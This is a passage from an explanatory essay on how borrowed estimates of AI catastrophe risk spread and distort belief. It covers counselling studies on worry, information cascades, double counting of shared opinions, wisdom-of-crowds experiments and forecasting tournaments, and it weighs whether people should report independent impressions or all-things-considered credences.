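Worry fell in some studies. *A randomized trial of breast cancer risk counseling* (1996) covers 239 women with a family history of the disease. Three months after counselling, the women counselled about their risk had less distress about breast cancer than those who had received general health education. In questionnaires from 500 women at the Manchester clinic, worry fell among those who had overestimated their risk and didn't change significantly among the rest. In *A randomized trial of specialist genetic assessment*, worry about breast cancer declined among women at low or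 moderate risk but not among those at high risk. This pattern fits the argument for tracing sources fairly well, since the women who became calmer were mostly those who got good news about their risk.

Other results fit it badly. Watson et al. (1999), in *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception and mental health*, followed women for a year after genetic counselling. Their average cancer anxiety score barely moved from about 10.3, though the proportion who called their worry a definite or severe problem fell from 18 to just under 12 percent. *Psychological impact of risk-stratified screening* reports on 184 women in England's breast screening programme who received estimates of their risk. Their beliefs about their risk rose or fell to match the estimates, but their average anxiety changed little. In *Risk perception after genetic counseling in patients with increased risk of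 cancer*, anxiety declined among people who had never had cancer but not among those who had, whose average stayed at about 5 on a seven-point scale. Risk estimates may do less to calm people who have already experienced the danger.

These studies probably make the case for keeping two numbers look better than it is. A counsellor replaces a mistaken figure with one based on the records of many thousands of women, and nobody has such a figure for AI catastrophe. By tracing sources, you can learn that five opinions all came from one, but not whether that one was right. Counsellors also listen, answer questions and usually have something practical to offer, such as extra screening, so something other than the new figure may have calmed the women. The relief also went mainly to people who had overestimated their risk, and we don't know who has overestimated the risk from AI.

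Even women at the Manchester clinic who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought didn't become significantly more worried. This should reassure anyone whose estimate rises after they trace its sources.

Information seems to work better when it comes from someone people trust and gives them something to compare the risk with. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that usually doesn't. When the risks were identical, people still found nuclear waste much more threatening. Their outrage had nearly as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. After they saw how the risk compared with normal levels, it still had as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference. Sandman's group thought a trusted, neutral source could do considerably better than a distrusted one. Few people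 in the AI debate look neutral to everyone, since the optimists often work for AI companies and the pessimists often campaign against them.

### How the practice could backfire

Keeping two numbers could make some people more afraid, because separating them requires thinking about AI catastrophe, looking up who said what and imagining how each figure could be right. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned about a very unlikely danger after discussing it, even though most of the discussion was credible reassurance. He suggests that talking about a danger makes it easier to picture. He also describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which people who heard one alarming and one reassuring account of a risk gave more weight to the alarming one, whether it came from industry or government. Someone who collects a range of p(doom)s to calm down may remember only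 the highest.

Anxious people may also start checking compulsively. Jo advises clinicians to ask patients whether they search for information about AI repeatedly or find it hard to stop, and whether they turn to AI systems for reassurance. One person in *Reassurance Robots* begged for advice on how to stop asking AI for reassurance, while another said that it always broke their spiral of OCD thoughts. A log of two credences gives such people something else to check. They might open it whenever an expert gives an interview, change a number by a point, feel better for an hour and then wonder whether they had weighted the expert correctly. In the 1996 trial of counselling, women who coped by monitoring (roughly, watching closely for signs of threat) became more distressed in general, whether or not they had discussed their risk. This suggests that watching a danger closely can prolong distress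 even when the information is sound.

Justin Matthews, a therapist CBS News interviewed, encourages people to read about AI if they want to understand it, but not if they are giving in to a worry. Revising the log only on fixed dates would make checking harder to justify, though it might not be enough for somebody with OCD. The mother in New Hampshire said her mind told her that constant thinking would somehow keep her safe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things are outside her control and that worrying about them does no good, apparently without needing to correct her estimate. Jo's suggested treatments include helping patients see threats more realistically, which is closest to the purpose of keeping two numbers, but also accepting uncertainty and restoring contact with other people.

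Keeping both numbers could also make people feel ashamed of having no view of their own. Most people have never worked out a probability of AI catastrophe, so they would have nothing to write in a column headed "independent impression." Jo notes that people who feel unable to keep up with AI can end up blaming themselves, and leaving that column empty could have the same effect. Nobody has measured how common this is.

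Someone embarrassed about having no independent view might also make up a number. If the only estimate they have heard is 25 percent, they might write down 20 because it feels about right, then average the two and get 22.5. The 20 came mostly from the 25, so they have counted the 25 twice. It would be better to admit to having no independent view, as Sam Clarke suggested for AI timelines. Leaving that column blank is honest, and they can still have an all-things-considered credence based entirely on other people's judgement.

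The most serious harm would be dismissing a sound warning because it was borrowed. Nearly everyone who leaves a town before a hurricane does so because of a forecast they couldn't have made themselves. Fear can be useful because it interrupts what people are doing and turns their attention to the danger. But people also protect themselves from fear by avoiding its source. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment at a state fair in which visitors watched films about smoking and lung cancer. Those who saw the most frightening films were less willing to have a chest X-ray than those who saw milder ones, although they did smoke less afterwards. Saying "That fear isn't really mine" could be an equally convenient way to avoid a subject. Jo says clinicians have to distinguish a valid concern from fear out of proportion to the threat. Knowing that a fear came from other people isn't enough to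 tell which it is.

People are also likely to apply the practice unevenly. Someone who wants to feel better has more reason to ask where the frightening numbers came from than where the comforting ones did. Suppose your impression is 10 percent. Five people tell you 30, all repeating one pessimist, and five tell you 2, all repeating one optimist. If you count everybody separately, the average is 15.5 percent. If you trace both groups to their sources, you average 10, 30 and 2 and get 14 percent. But if you trace only the frightening group and believe you have been careful, you count the pessimist once and the optimist five times. You then get 7.1 percent, which is lower than your own impression.

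## How do borrowed estimates distort what a community believes?

Borrowed estimates distort what a community believes through information cascades and double counting, both of which can happen even when everyone is honest. In a cascade, most people's evidence never reaches the group. Double counting includes everyone's evidence but gives far more weight to the people who spoke early than to those who spoke late.

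### How a cascade forms

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) define a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to copy them regardless of his or her own information. They wanted to explain why people in one place behave alike and why their behaviour can change suddenly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar theory the same year.

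Suppose the members of a community decide, one after another, whether AI catastrophe is a serious danger. Both answers are equally likely at first. Each person studies the question alone, reaches a finding that has a two in three chance of being right, and then announces an answer. Everyone hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. If a person's evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own finding.

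Suppose the danger is real, but the first person's study suggests that it isn't, so she says no. The second person's study also suggests no, and he agrees with her. The third person's study suggests yes, but she can work out that the first two each found some reason to say no. Her one finding can't outweigh their two, so she says no as well. The fourth person knows that she would have said no whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, and he says no too, as does everyone after him.

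A cascade begins as soon as one answer leads by two. The first two people are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine. In the other four cases they disagree, their findings cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. Disagreement only delays the cascade, and a cascade is four times as likely to form on the right answer as on the wrong one. The community therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however large it is. There is a 98 percent chance that a cascade has begun by the time ten people have chosen.

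If people had instead written down their findings in secret and taken a majority vote, a group of 11 would be wrong about 12 percent of the time and a group of 101 about 0.03 percent of the time. The community has the evidence it needs to get the right answer, but after the first few people, nobody's choice reveals what they found. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin. Under that rule the community is wrong two times in seven, because others can mistake the result of a coin toss for a second finding.

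The people in this example reason sensibly when they adopt the leading answer. Once an answer leads by two findings, it has an 80 percent chance of being right, and even someone whose own study disagrees should think it 67 percent likely. An outsider goes wrong by treating a thousand people's agreement as a thousand separate findings, when their choices reflect a lead of only two.

A community can be wrong more often when a well-informed person speaks first. Suppose the first speaker is right 70 percent of the time and everyone else is still right two times in three. Anyone whose own evidence points the other way should defer to her, so everyone repeats her conclusion and the community is wrong 30 percent of the time instead of 20. This is worrying for a community whose AI timelines may come from about ten people, as Sam Clarke suspected.

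Because a cascade depends on so little evidence, a little more can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that a thousand people whose findings are right three times in four will, with no outside news, settle on the right answer 81 percent of the time. If everyone also hears about ten public findings along the way, each no more reliable than one person's own, the figure rises to 98 percent. News about AI arrives all the time, so a community probably won't stay stuck on a question that news can settle, such as whether AI can write good software. News bears much less directly on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and people can interpret the same test result as a warning or a reassurance.

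### Cascades in the laboratory and outside it

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse. A ball drawn from either urn therefore pointed to the correct urn two times in three, as in the AI example. Participants didn't know which urn was being used. They took turns privately seeing one ball from it and announcing a guess, and earned money if the guess was right. The first two balls match in five rounds out of nine on average, so cascades could often start. They formed in most rounds where the early guesses gave later participants good reason to ignore their own ball.

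The experiment shows that people can infer other people's evidence from their choices and will abandon their own evidence when they should. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in real communities, because the participants knew exactly how reliable each ball was and had no reputation to protect. A person deciding whether to worry about AI doesn't know how reliable their own or anyone else's judgement is.

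*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) collects examples from less artificial settings. In experiments, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information. Patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had. When researchers ran several separate music sites on which listeners could see what earlier visitors had downloaded, a song's popularity on one site was only weakly related to its popularity on another.

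Agreement can also have causes other than a cascade, though. The 1992 paper lists four: people may punish dissenters, gain from doing what others do, enjoy conforming, or explain their reasons well enough to convince one another. In AI safety, a fifth is that the field mostly attracts people who are already worried. Punishment and the pleasure of conforming usually grow stronger as more people join in, whereas a cascade is as easy to overturn after a million people as after ten. If a community has kept the same opinion for years while a lot of relevant evidence came in, something other than a cascade is probably sustaining it.

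### Why exact credences are harder to lock

The theory fits yes-or-no decisions best, such as whether to sign an open letter or change careers. People who state an exact credence reveal some of their own evidence. If everyone else says 20 percent and your own evidence is slightly reassuring, you might say 19, and the next person can infer your evidence from the lower number. The 2021 survey explains that cascades don't normally form when people can adjust their choices by any amount. Banerjee's model is an exception, because people in it choose any point on a line but gain only if they choose exactly the right one. They therefore do better to copy someone who might be exactly right than to choose a point nearby.

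Hardly anyone gives an estimate as precise as 19 percent. One person whose evidence implies 8 percent and another whose evidence implies 12 percent will both say "about 10", so listeners will learn nothing about how they differ.

Coarse answers can stop people from learning anything from one another. In an example from the survey, people can choose only 0, 50 or 100 percent, and their findings are right 70 percent of the time. After studying the question, the first person puts the probability at either 70 or 30 percent. Both are closer to 50 than to 0 or 100, so she says 50 whatever she found. The second person learns nothing from her answer and also says 50, and so does everyone else. If any two people with the same finding had shared it, they would have reached about 84 or 16 percent, and each would have answered 100 or 0. Something similar can happen when everyone answers a question about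 AI catastrophe with "maybe".

The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows why it matters which question people answer. Their estimates varied too widely for a cascade about the number to be likely, but none was below 5 percent, so they all seem to agree that the danger is serious. That agreement could have come from a cascade or from the choice of whom to invite, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

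### How early speakers come to count for more

People who state exact credences can still mislead one another by counting the same opinion more than once. Gregory Lewis illustrated this by adding a third person, Charlie, to his story about Adam and Beatrice, who were 80 and 40 percent sure that a tree was an oak. Beatrice hears Adam's figure, averages it with her own and now says 60. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40 percent, averages it with the 80 and the 60 he has heard and gets 60.

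Their three independent estimates average only 53 percent. Charlie's estimate was too high because Beatrice's 60 percent already gave Adam's opinion half the weight, so Charlie used what Lewis calls "one-and-a-half helpings" of it. Adam's view makes up half of Charlie's final figure, Charlie's own a third, and Beatrice's only a sixth.

The error is much larger when one person's p(doom) is unusual. Suppose ten people discuss AI catastrophe. One privately thinks the chance is 50 percent, and the other nine think it is 5 percent. They speak in turn, and each states the average of their own estimate and every figure stated so far. The worried person goes first and says 50. The second averages 5 and 50 and says 27.5. The third averages 5, 50 and 27.5 and also gets 27.5, as does everyone after that.

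A poll of the ten would give an average of about 30 percent, while their private estimates average 9.5 percent. The poll would also make them look far more certain than they should be. Nine identical answers of 27.5 percent would look like strong evidence for that figure, even though none of the ten reached it by thinking about AI.

The result depends heavily on when the worried person speaks:

| Worried person's turn | What the later speakers say | Average of the ten stated figures |
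| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 27.5 percent | 29.8 percent |
| Second | 12.5 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Fifth | 6.5 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Tenth | Nobody speaks later | 5.5 percent |

The private estimates are the same in every row, so the average should always be 9.5. Under this rule, the first speaker's private estimate gets 55 percent of the weight in the group's average and the tenth speaker's gets 1 percent. Adding more people doesn't solve the problem, because the first speaker's share never falls below half.

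A community's growth can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose ten people work separately and all arrive at 30 percent. Ten newcomers then join one at a time, and each privately thinks 5 percent. Each newcomer averages their own view with every estimate stated so far and reports 27.7 percent. The average stated estimate falls only from 30 to 28.9 percent, although the average private estimate is 17.5 percent. Half of the members privately think the risk is small, but someone who saw only the stated figures would conclude that newcomers nearly always come to agree with the founders.

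### Why listeners can't undo it

In double counting, unlike in a cascade, someone who knows the order of speakers and the rule they followed can in principle recover the private estimates. The third speaker's own estimate is three times her stated figure minus the two earlier figures, which is 82.5 − 50 − 27.5, or 5 percent. No such calculation would help in the community that locked onto the wrong answer, because the later people would have said the same thing whatever they had found.

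In practice, listeners rarely know who had heard whom, and people don't all follow the same rule for combining others' estimates with their own. Someone who says 27.5 percent might have averaged a private estimate of 5 percent with a friend's 50, or might have thought 27.5 all along and ignored everyone. Many people also change their figures several times after hearing from people they have influenced, so there is no single order of speakers.

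Rounding can ruin the calculation even when you know everything else. If the tenth speaker rounds 27.5 percent to 30, multiplying by ten and subtracting the other nine figures gives a private estimate of 30 percent, when the true one is 5. Working backwards from Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" would be even harder.

### Do people allow for the overlap?

Economists use the terms correlation neglect and redundancy neglect for the failure to allow for shared sources. Avoiding it is hard. Eyster and Rabin (2013) argue in *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* that in most situations a rational person must "anti-imitate" some of the people they observe, which means moving away from those people's views.

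Suppose Ruth, Sam, Tess and Will all start at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Ruth finds evidence that doubles her odds, and says 18 percent. Sam and Tess both hear her, and each finds separate evidence that doubles the odds again, so they both say 31 percent. Will has no evidence of his own but hears all three figures. If he treats them as independent, he multiplies his odds by 2, 4 and 4, and ends at 78 percent. But the three pieces of evidence together multiply the odds by only 8, so the right answer is 47 percent. To get there, Will has to multiply Sam's factor of 4 by Tess's and then divide by Ruth's factor of 2, because Sam's and Tess's both include it. This means that if Sam's and Tess's figures stay the same, a higher figure from Ruth should lower Will's.

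Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people make this kind of correction. Each participant privately saw a number, then entered an estimate of the sum of their own number and those of everyone before them. When participants went one at a time and could see all the earlier entries, they only had to add their own number to the last entry. If the first person's number is 3 and the second's is 2, they enter 3 and 5, and a third person with a 1 should enter 6. Someone who overlooks the overlap adds their number to all the earlier entries and enters 9. Three quarters of the participants used the right method. The remaining quarter made the group copy too much, but the harm was mild.

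The results were much worse when four people moved at once, which is a better model of how people talk about AI. Most participants needed to subtract some of the entries they saw, but they did so 35 percent of the time when the need was clearest and 16 percent overall. Eyster and colleagues found that the late entries were far too extreme, and that on average participants would have earned substantially more if they had ignored everyone before them.

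These participants had a clear arithmetical task, knew who could see what, and were playing for money. People who exchange p(doom)s at a conference know much less about one another's sources, so they probably correct for shared sources even less. But their evidence isn't a set of numbers that adds up without limit, so their errors needn't grow in the same way. In the ten-person example everyone averages, so the result can't go beyond the most extreme private estimate.

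People sometimes do better in ordinary conversation. *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment on how information spreads between people who know each other, examined whether participants who received the same clue by several routes counted it again each time or remembered its source and counted it once. The data fitted the second explanation better. However, the information travelled at most two steps from its source, and people can fairly easily keep track of a source that close. Evan Gaensbauer's acquaintances, who in 2018 had their AI forecast from "smart people", had already lost track of its source.

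### Complacency spreads the same way

Neither mechanism favours alarm. In the cascade example, the community has a one in five chance of settling on dismissal if the danger is real, and the same chance of settling on fear if it isn't.

A cascade may tilt in one direction when people see only some of one another's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that a research paper can suffer a cascade of rejections but not of acceptances, because the process ends once a journal accepts it. Worry about AI is probably lopsided in a similar way. On a forum about AI risk, people who conclude that the danger is small tend to leave, so readers mostly see the choices of those who stayed. In an ordinary office, someone who is privately worried may say nothing, so colleagues who are wondering whether to worry see only people who seem calm. Each group could mistake what it sees for a large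 body of evidence.

Double counting can also produce too little concern. Suppose the first of ten speakers thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and the other nine privately think it is 50. If each of the nine averages their own estimate with the first speaker's, they will all say 27.5 percent, and the group's average will be about 25 percent instead of 45.5. The nine would also say 27.5 if they privately thought 5 percent and the first speaker said 50.

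## Does stating independent impressions protect a community?

If everyone in a community published their independent impression, the cascade in the last section could not start. Later speakers would hear what earlier ones had found as well as what they had concluded, so the community could count its members' separate findings. The ten people who averaged one another's percentages would benefit too, because nobody's figure would include anybody else's and it wouldn't matter who spoke first.

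Stating independent impressions can protect a community even if its members defer as much as they like when they make decisions, as long as they tell others the probability they held before deferring.

Nobody seems to have compared communities that follow this norm with communities that don't. But researchers have measured how a group's accuracy changes when its members see one another's estimates, and one company that collects forecasts redesigned its website because of the results.

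### When people see other people's estimates

In Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 144 students in Zurich worked in groups of 12, each student in a closed cubicle. They answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40 percent of the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing about other people's answers on the remaining two.

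Many students' first guesses about the murders were far off, but the geometric mean of those guesses was 174. The ordinary average was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. When students could see other people's answers, their estimates drew together, but the collective estimate did not get significantly closer to the truth. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it, and the students became more confident.

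A group can converge without learning anything because of a simple identity:

(error of the average)² = average of the individual errors² − variance of the estimates

Suppose three analysts estimate a company's earnings per share, and the true figure is 20 cents. Working alone, they estimate 10, 20 and 45 cents, which average 25. Each then sees this average and moves halfway towards it, to 17.5, 22.5 and 35. Their average squared error falls from 241.7 to 79.2, but the variance of their estimates falls by exactly as much, from 216.7 to 54.2. The group's average is still 25 cents, so its squared error is also unchanged, at 25. Anyone who meets the analysts now will find them in fairly close agreement and will probably trust their average more than they should.

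Lorenz and colleagues warn decision-makers about this kind of advice, which looks independent and certain but may be neither. Their experiment is weaker evidence that influence makes a group's average worse. The collective error even fell slightly among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their questions, for which the ordinary average was too high and the students' typical guesses were too low, so seeing the average moved their guesses closer to the truth.

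Influence can also help more reliably. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network (where a few people have much more influence than the rest) or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

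The three analysts show how both results are possible:

| What the analysts do | Their estimates (cents) | Average | Typical analyst's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work alone | 10, 20, 45 | 25 | 11.7 |
| All move halfway to the average | 17.5, 22.5, 35 | 25 | 6.7 |
| The same, but the best-informed analyst stays put | 17.5, 20, 35 | 24.2 | 5.8 |
| The others move halfway to the analyst who said 45 | 27.5, 32.5, 45 | 35 | 15 |
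| The others move halfway to the analyst who said 20 | 15, 20, 32.5 | 22.5 | 5.8 |

If people who know more revise less, seeing the average estimate moves the group towards the truth. If everyone listens to one person, the result depends on how accurate that person is.

Later work suggests that there is no general rule about whether influence helps. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a mathematical model in which the effect depends on how accurate and how varied the group's initial estimates are. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a network's shape can't predict the effect of influence by itself, because the shape's effect depends on the spread of people's first estimates.

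Discussion of AI catastrophe probably resembles the centralised networks more than the decentralised ones. When Clarke asked forum users whom they deferred to on AI timelines, a few names dominated the answers. It also isn't clear that the people who know most about AI revise their estimates least. Someone may stay at 2 percent or 90 percent because they know a great deal or because they are stubborn, and no one can yet check which.

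### Forecasters who couldn't see the consensus

The best evidence for the norm comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Users could originally see each other's forecasts, and the average, before making their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used records of which pages each user had opened. In 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015, users who had looked at other people's forecasts relied less on their own information and were individually more accurate. But the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was closer to the actual earnings 59 percent of the time.

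Users who know little may be more likely to look at other people's forecasts, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the company in 2015. They hid the other forecasts from randomly chosen users and paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by someone who could see them. The blind forecasts were slightly worse individually, but their average was closer to the actual result for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally good, the blind one would do this well by chance only about one time in forty. Da and Huang report much stronger significance, but when they counted only clear differences, the blind average was closer 58 times and the other 38, so the advantage was moderate.

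In the pilot stage, the website showed users everyone else's forecasts as soon as they had made their own, and then let them revise. Each user therefore produced something like an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate, minutes apart. For 10 of the 13 companies in the pilot, the typical revised forecast was closer to the truth than the typical initial one. But the average of the initial forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Taking other people's forecasts into account usually improved individual forecasts but made the group's average worse.

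Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's in 56.7 percent of cases before the experiment and in 64.1 percent in the following year. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts.

Da and Huang also studied influential users, identified partly by how often others viewed their forecasts. These users were no more accurate than anyone else, but the consensus later moved toward their forecasts, so their early mistakes tended to survive into the final average. Overconfident users could improve the average because they put more weight on their own information. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites a related finding that selecting the predictions of people who resist social influence improved a group's accuracy. So a community may benefit from a few members who trust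 themselves more than Lewis would allow, even if those members would be better off deferring.

These results don't transfer neatly to p(doom). Estimize users included companies' customers and possibly their employees, who may know things that nobody on Wall Street does, and that information was lost when they copied the consensus. Much less of the evidence on AI catastrophe is private. Staff at AI companies see models before anyone else, but most people are interpreting the same published papers, so the norm can protect only their separate judgements of what those papers imply. Those judgements are worth protecting, as the example of the two meteorologists showed, but pooling them can't take a group beyond what the shared evidence supports.

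### The deference that helps you and the deference that helps the group

A reader of Lewis's essay on modesty reported some simulations that explain why accurate individuals can make an inaccurate group. A crowd guesses a cow's weight, one person at a time. Each person sees the cow imperfectly and knows the average of the earlier guesses. If D is the share of weight they give to the crowd, each says:

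guess = D × (crowd's average) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

Individual guesses were most accurate when D was about 78 percent, except perhaps over very long periods. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the cow's true weight. The average still reached it eventually unless everybody deferred completely, so this wasn't a cascade.

The formula implies a very slow approach. Suppose the crowd has 100 people, whose observations are all equally reliable, and the first simply reports what they see:

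| Deference (D) | First person's share of the crowd's final average | Independent observers who would do as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 1 percent | 100 |
| 50 percent | 11 percent | about 42 |
| 78 percent | 39 percent | about 6 |
| 90 percent | 66 percent | about 2 |

At 78 percent deference, a hundred people together know about as much as six people who never spoke to one another.

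The reader compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. As long as the group defers less than about 78 percent, anyone who wants an accurate guess should repeat the group's average. If everyone does so, the group stops learning. Above that level, the average is so inaccurate that a person does better by adding some of their own judgment.

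The simulations are unpublished, and their author stressed that the results depend on the assumptions, so the 78 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI. The conflict arises because each person can report only one number. Someone who can give two numbers can report what they saw of the cow and bet on the crowd's average. The crowd then learns as fast as if nobody deferred, and the individual's bet is no less accurate.

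### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The closest thing to a test on AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on various threats to humanity or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast the chances of disaster, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded were paid.

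The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent for extinction from AI alone. Both groups gave these figures after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially moved the other.

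This is the opposite of a cascade. If an expert at 6 percent and a superforecaster at 1 percent had accepted each other as peers and averaged their estimates, both would have ended at 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues say the result would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. Participants have offered more mundane reasons. One waited more than a week for replies to written comments and had forgotten the question by the time they came. Another blamed strong team identities. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

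The tournament shows that people don't always converge when they hear one another's estimates, even with money at stake. It's weaker evidence about a community of friends and colleagues, because most participants were strangers trading written comments. One of its results supports publishing impressions. Participants who were very concerned about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Someone who is reassured or alarmed by what "everyone" thinks may therefore be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist, and a list of separate estimates would correct that.

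The figures are now dated. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since resolved. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

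The follow-up also supports pooling separate forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. A community therefore can't use this record to decide whose p(doom) deserves more weight. Pooling didn't correct the AI forecasts, though, because nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

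The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people, some of whom thought an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had a 20 percent chance, while the others thought it had a 0.12 percent chance. They worked together to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most, but neither side changed its estimate substantially. An outsider who knows both groups' estimates still has to choose how to combine them. The plain average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent.

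### Errors that people share without copying

Publishing impressions stops people from copying one another's conclusions, but they can still make the same mistake if they have learned from the same essays. We can estimate how much this matters with a standard formula. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of n impressions is only as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

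independent ones. If the correlation is 0.3, a hundred impressions are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and ten thousand are worth hardly any more. Even with a correlation of 0.1, no number of people can be worth more than ten. Nobody knows the correlation for AI catastrophe, but it would be surprising if it were small among people who have all read Yudkowsky and Carlsmith.

Carlsmith's reviewers gave overall figures that differed far too much for them to have copied one another's conclusions, but most of them started from the same six steps. If there is a route to catastrophe that bypasses those steps, everyone who only multiplied the six probabilities left it out, and averaging their answers doesn't correct the error. A community could reduce this kind of overlap by asking some reviewers to write their own list of steps before reading anyone else's.

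Shared arguments are often good, so removing all common information would be a mistake. Da and Huang's blind forecasters could still see the Wall Street consensus, which gave them a sensible starting point and prevented completely uninformed guesses.

The wording of a question can also push everybody the same way. According to a reader of the institute's announcement, members of the public who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave answers about six orders of magnitude lower than those who used percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised the researchers, but thought it would be smaller among experts, who had mostly considered the question already. If a community asks everyone for their p(doom) as a percentage, the answers could all be too high even if nobody has seen anyone else's.

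### Who is there to be asked

Selection is harder to correct than shared reading, because the missing opinions belong to people who have left or who never joined. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay about AI catastrophe. The 100 it convinces put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, and the other 900 put it at 2 percent, so the average is 4.8 percent. Eighty of the convinced readers and nine of the others then join a community concerned with AI risk. Although all 89 members report honestly and defer to no one, their published independent impressions average 27 percent.

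The organisers of the 2022 tournament wanted a range of views, but they recruited partly by advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected a subtler form of selection, which might explain part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Superforecasters were used to spending a lot of time on forecasting tournaments, but this was a much stranger thing for a specialist to agree to. The specialists who agreed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore readier to believe in strange dangers. The reader suggested giving participants personality tests to find out.

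Members of a community can't correct for selection by being more independent, but they can describe who answered and how the group found them, and look for people who read the arguments and didn't join. In the example, asking 50 randomly chosen readers of the essay would give a better idea of what its readers think than asking all 89 members.

### What other people do with the figures

Impressions usually vary more than the credences people reach after deferring, so a list of them gives outsiders more extreme numbers to quote. The three analysts' highest estimate was 45 cents when they worked alone and 35 after they had seen the average. A campaigner who wants a frightening p(doom), or a company that wants a reassuring one, will find a more useful number among the impressions. As Hinton's case shows, people who publish both figures can't control which one gets repeated.

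Publishing impressions also means publishing those of people who have done little work. Suppose five careful forecasters are each typically off by 5 points and five careless ones by 20, and all their errors are independent. The average of the careful five will typically be off by about 2.2 points. If you add the careless five and weight everyone equally, the typical error roughly doubles to 4.6 points. If you instead give each careless forecaster a sixteenth of a careful one's weight, they improve the average very slightly. To do that you need to know who was careless, so a published impression is much more useful if its author says whether it took a year of research or five minutes.

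## Which number should guide decisions, and which should be said aloud?

Most writers who recommend keeping two numbers would base decisions on the all-things-considered credence and tell other people either the independent impression or both. Aird advised saying which belief you are reporting and acting on the all-things-considered one. He also tries to feel comfortable reporting his independent impression when people with more expertise disagree.

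He followed this advice when considering whether an unrecoverable dystopia is more likely than extinction. He chose research and jobs based on his all-things-considered belief, but sometimes reported his independent impression to help prevent information cascades.

For a private decision, such as whether to change your pension, it is hard to object to using the all-things-considered credence, because it draws on evidence that your impression leaves out. Using it is more controversial when hundreds of people who talk to one another are all choosing what to work on.

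### When a whole community acts on the same credence

A commenter called xccf gave Aird several reasons to let your impression guide research and career decisions instead. If everyone does so, the spread of careers will match the spread of impressions, which xccf considered a decent first approximation to what the community should believe. If everyone acts on similar all-things-considered beliefs, too many people may prepare for whichever scenario seems most likely. People also understand their own views in more detail than other people's. Someone who picks a project out of deference to an expert may later learn from the expert that the expert's view, properly understood, gives little reason to do it. People may also be more motivated by work whose point they can see for themselves.

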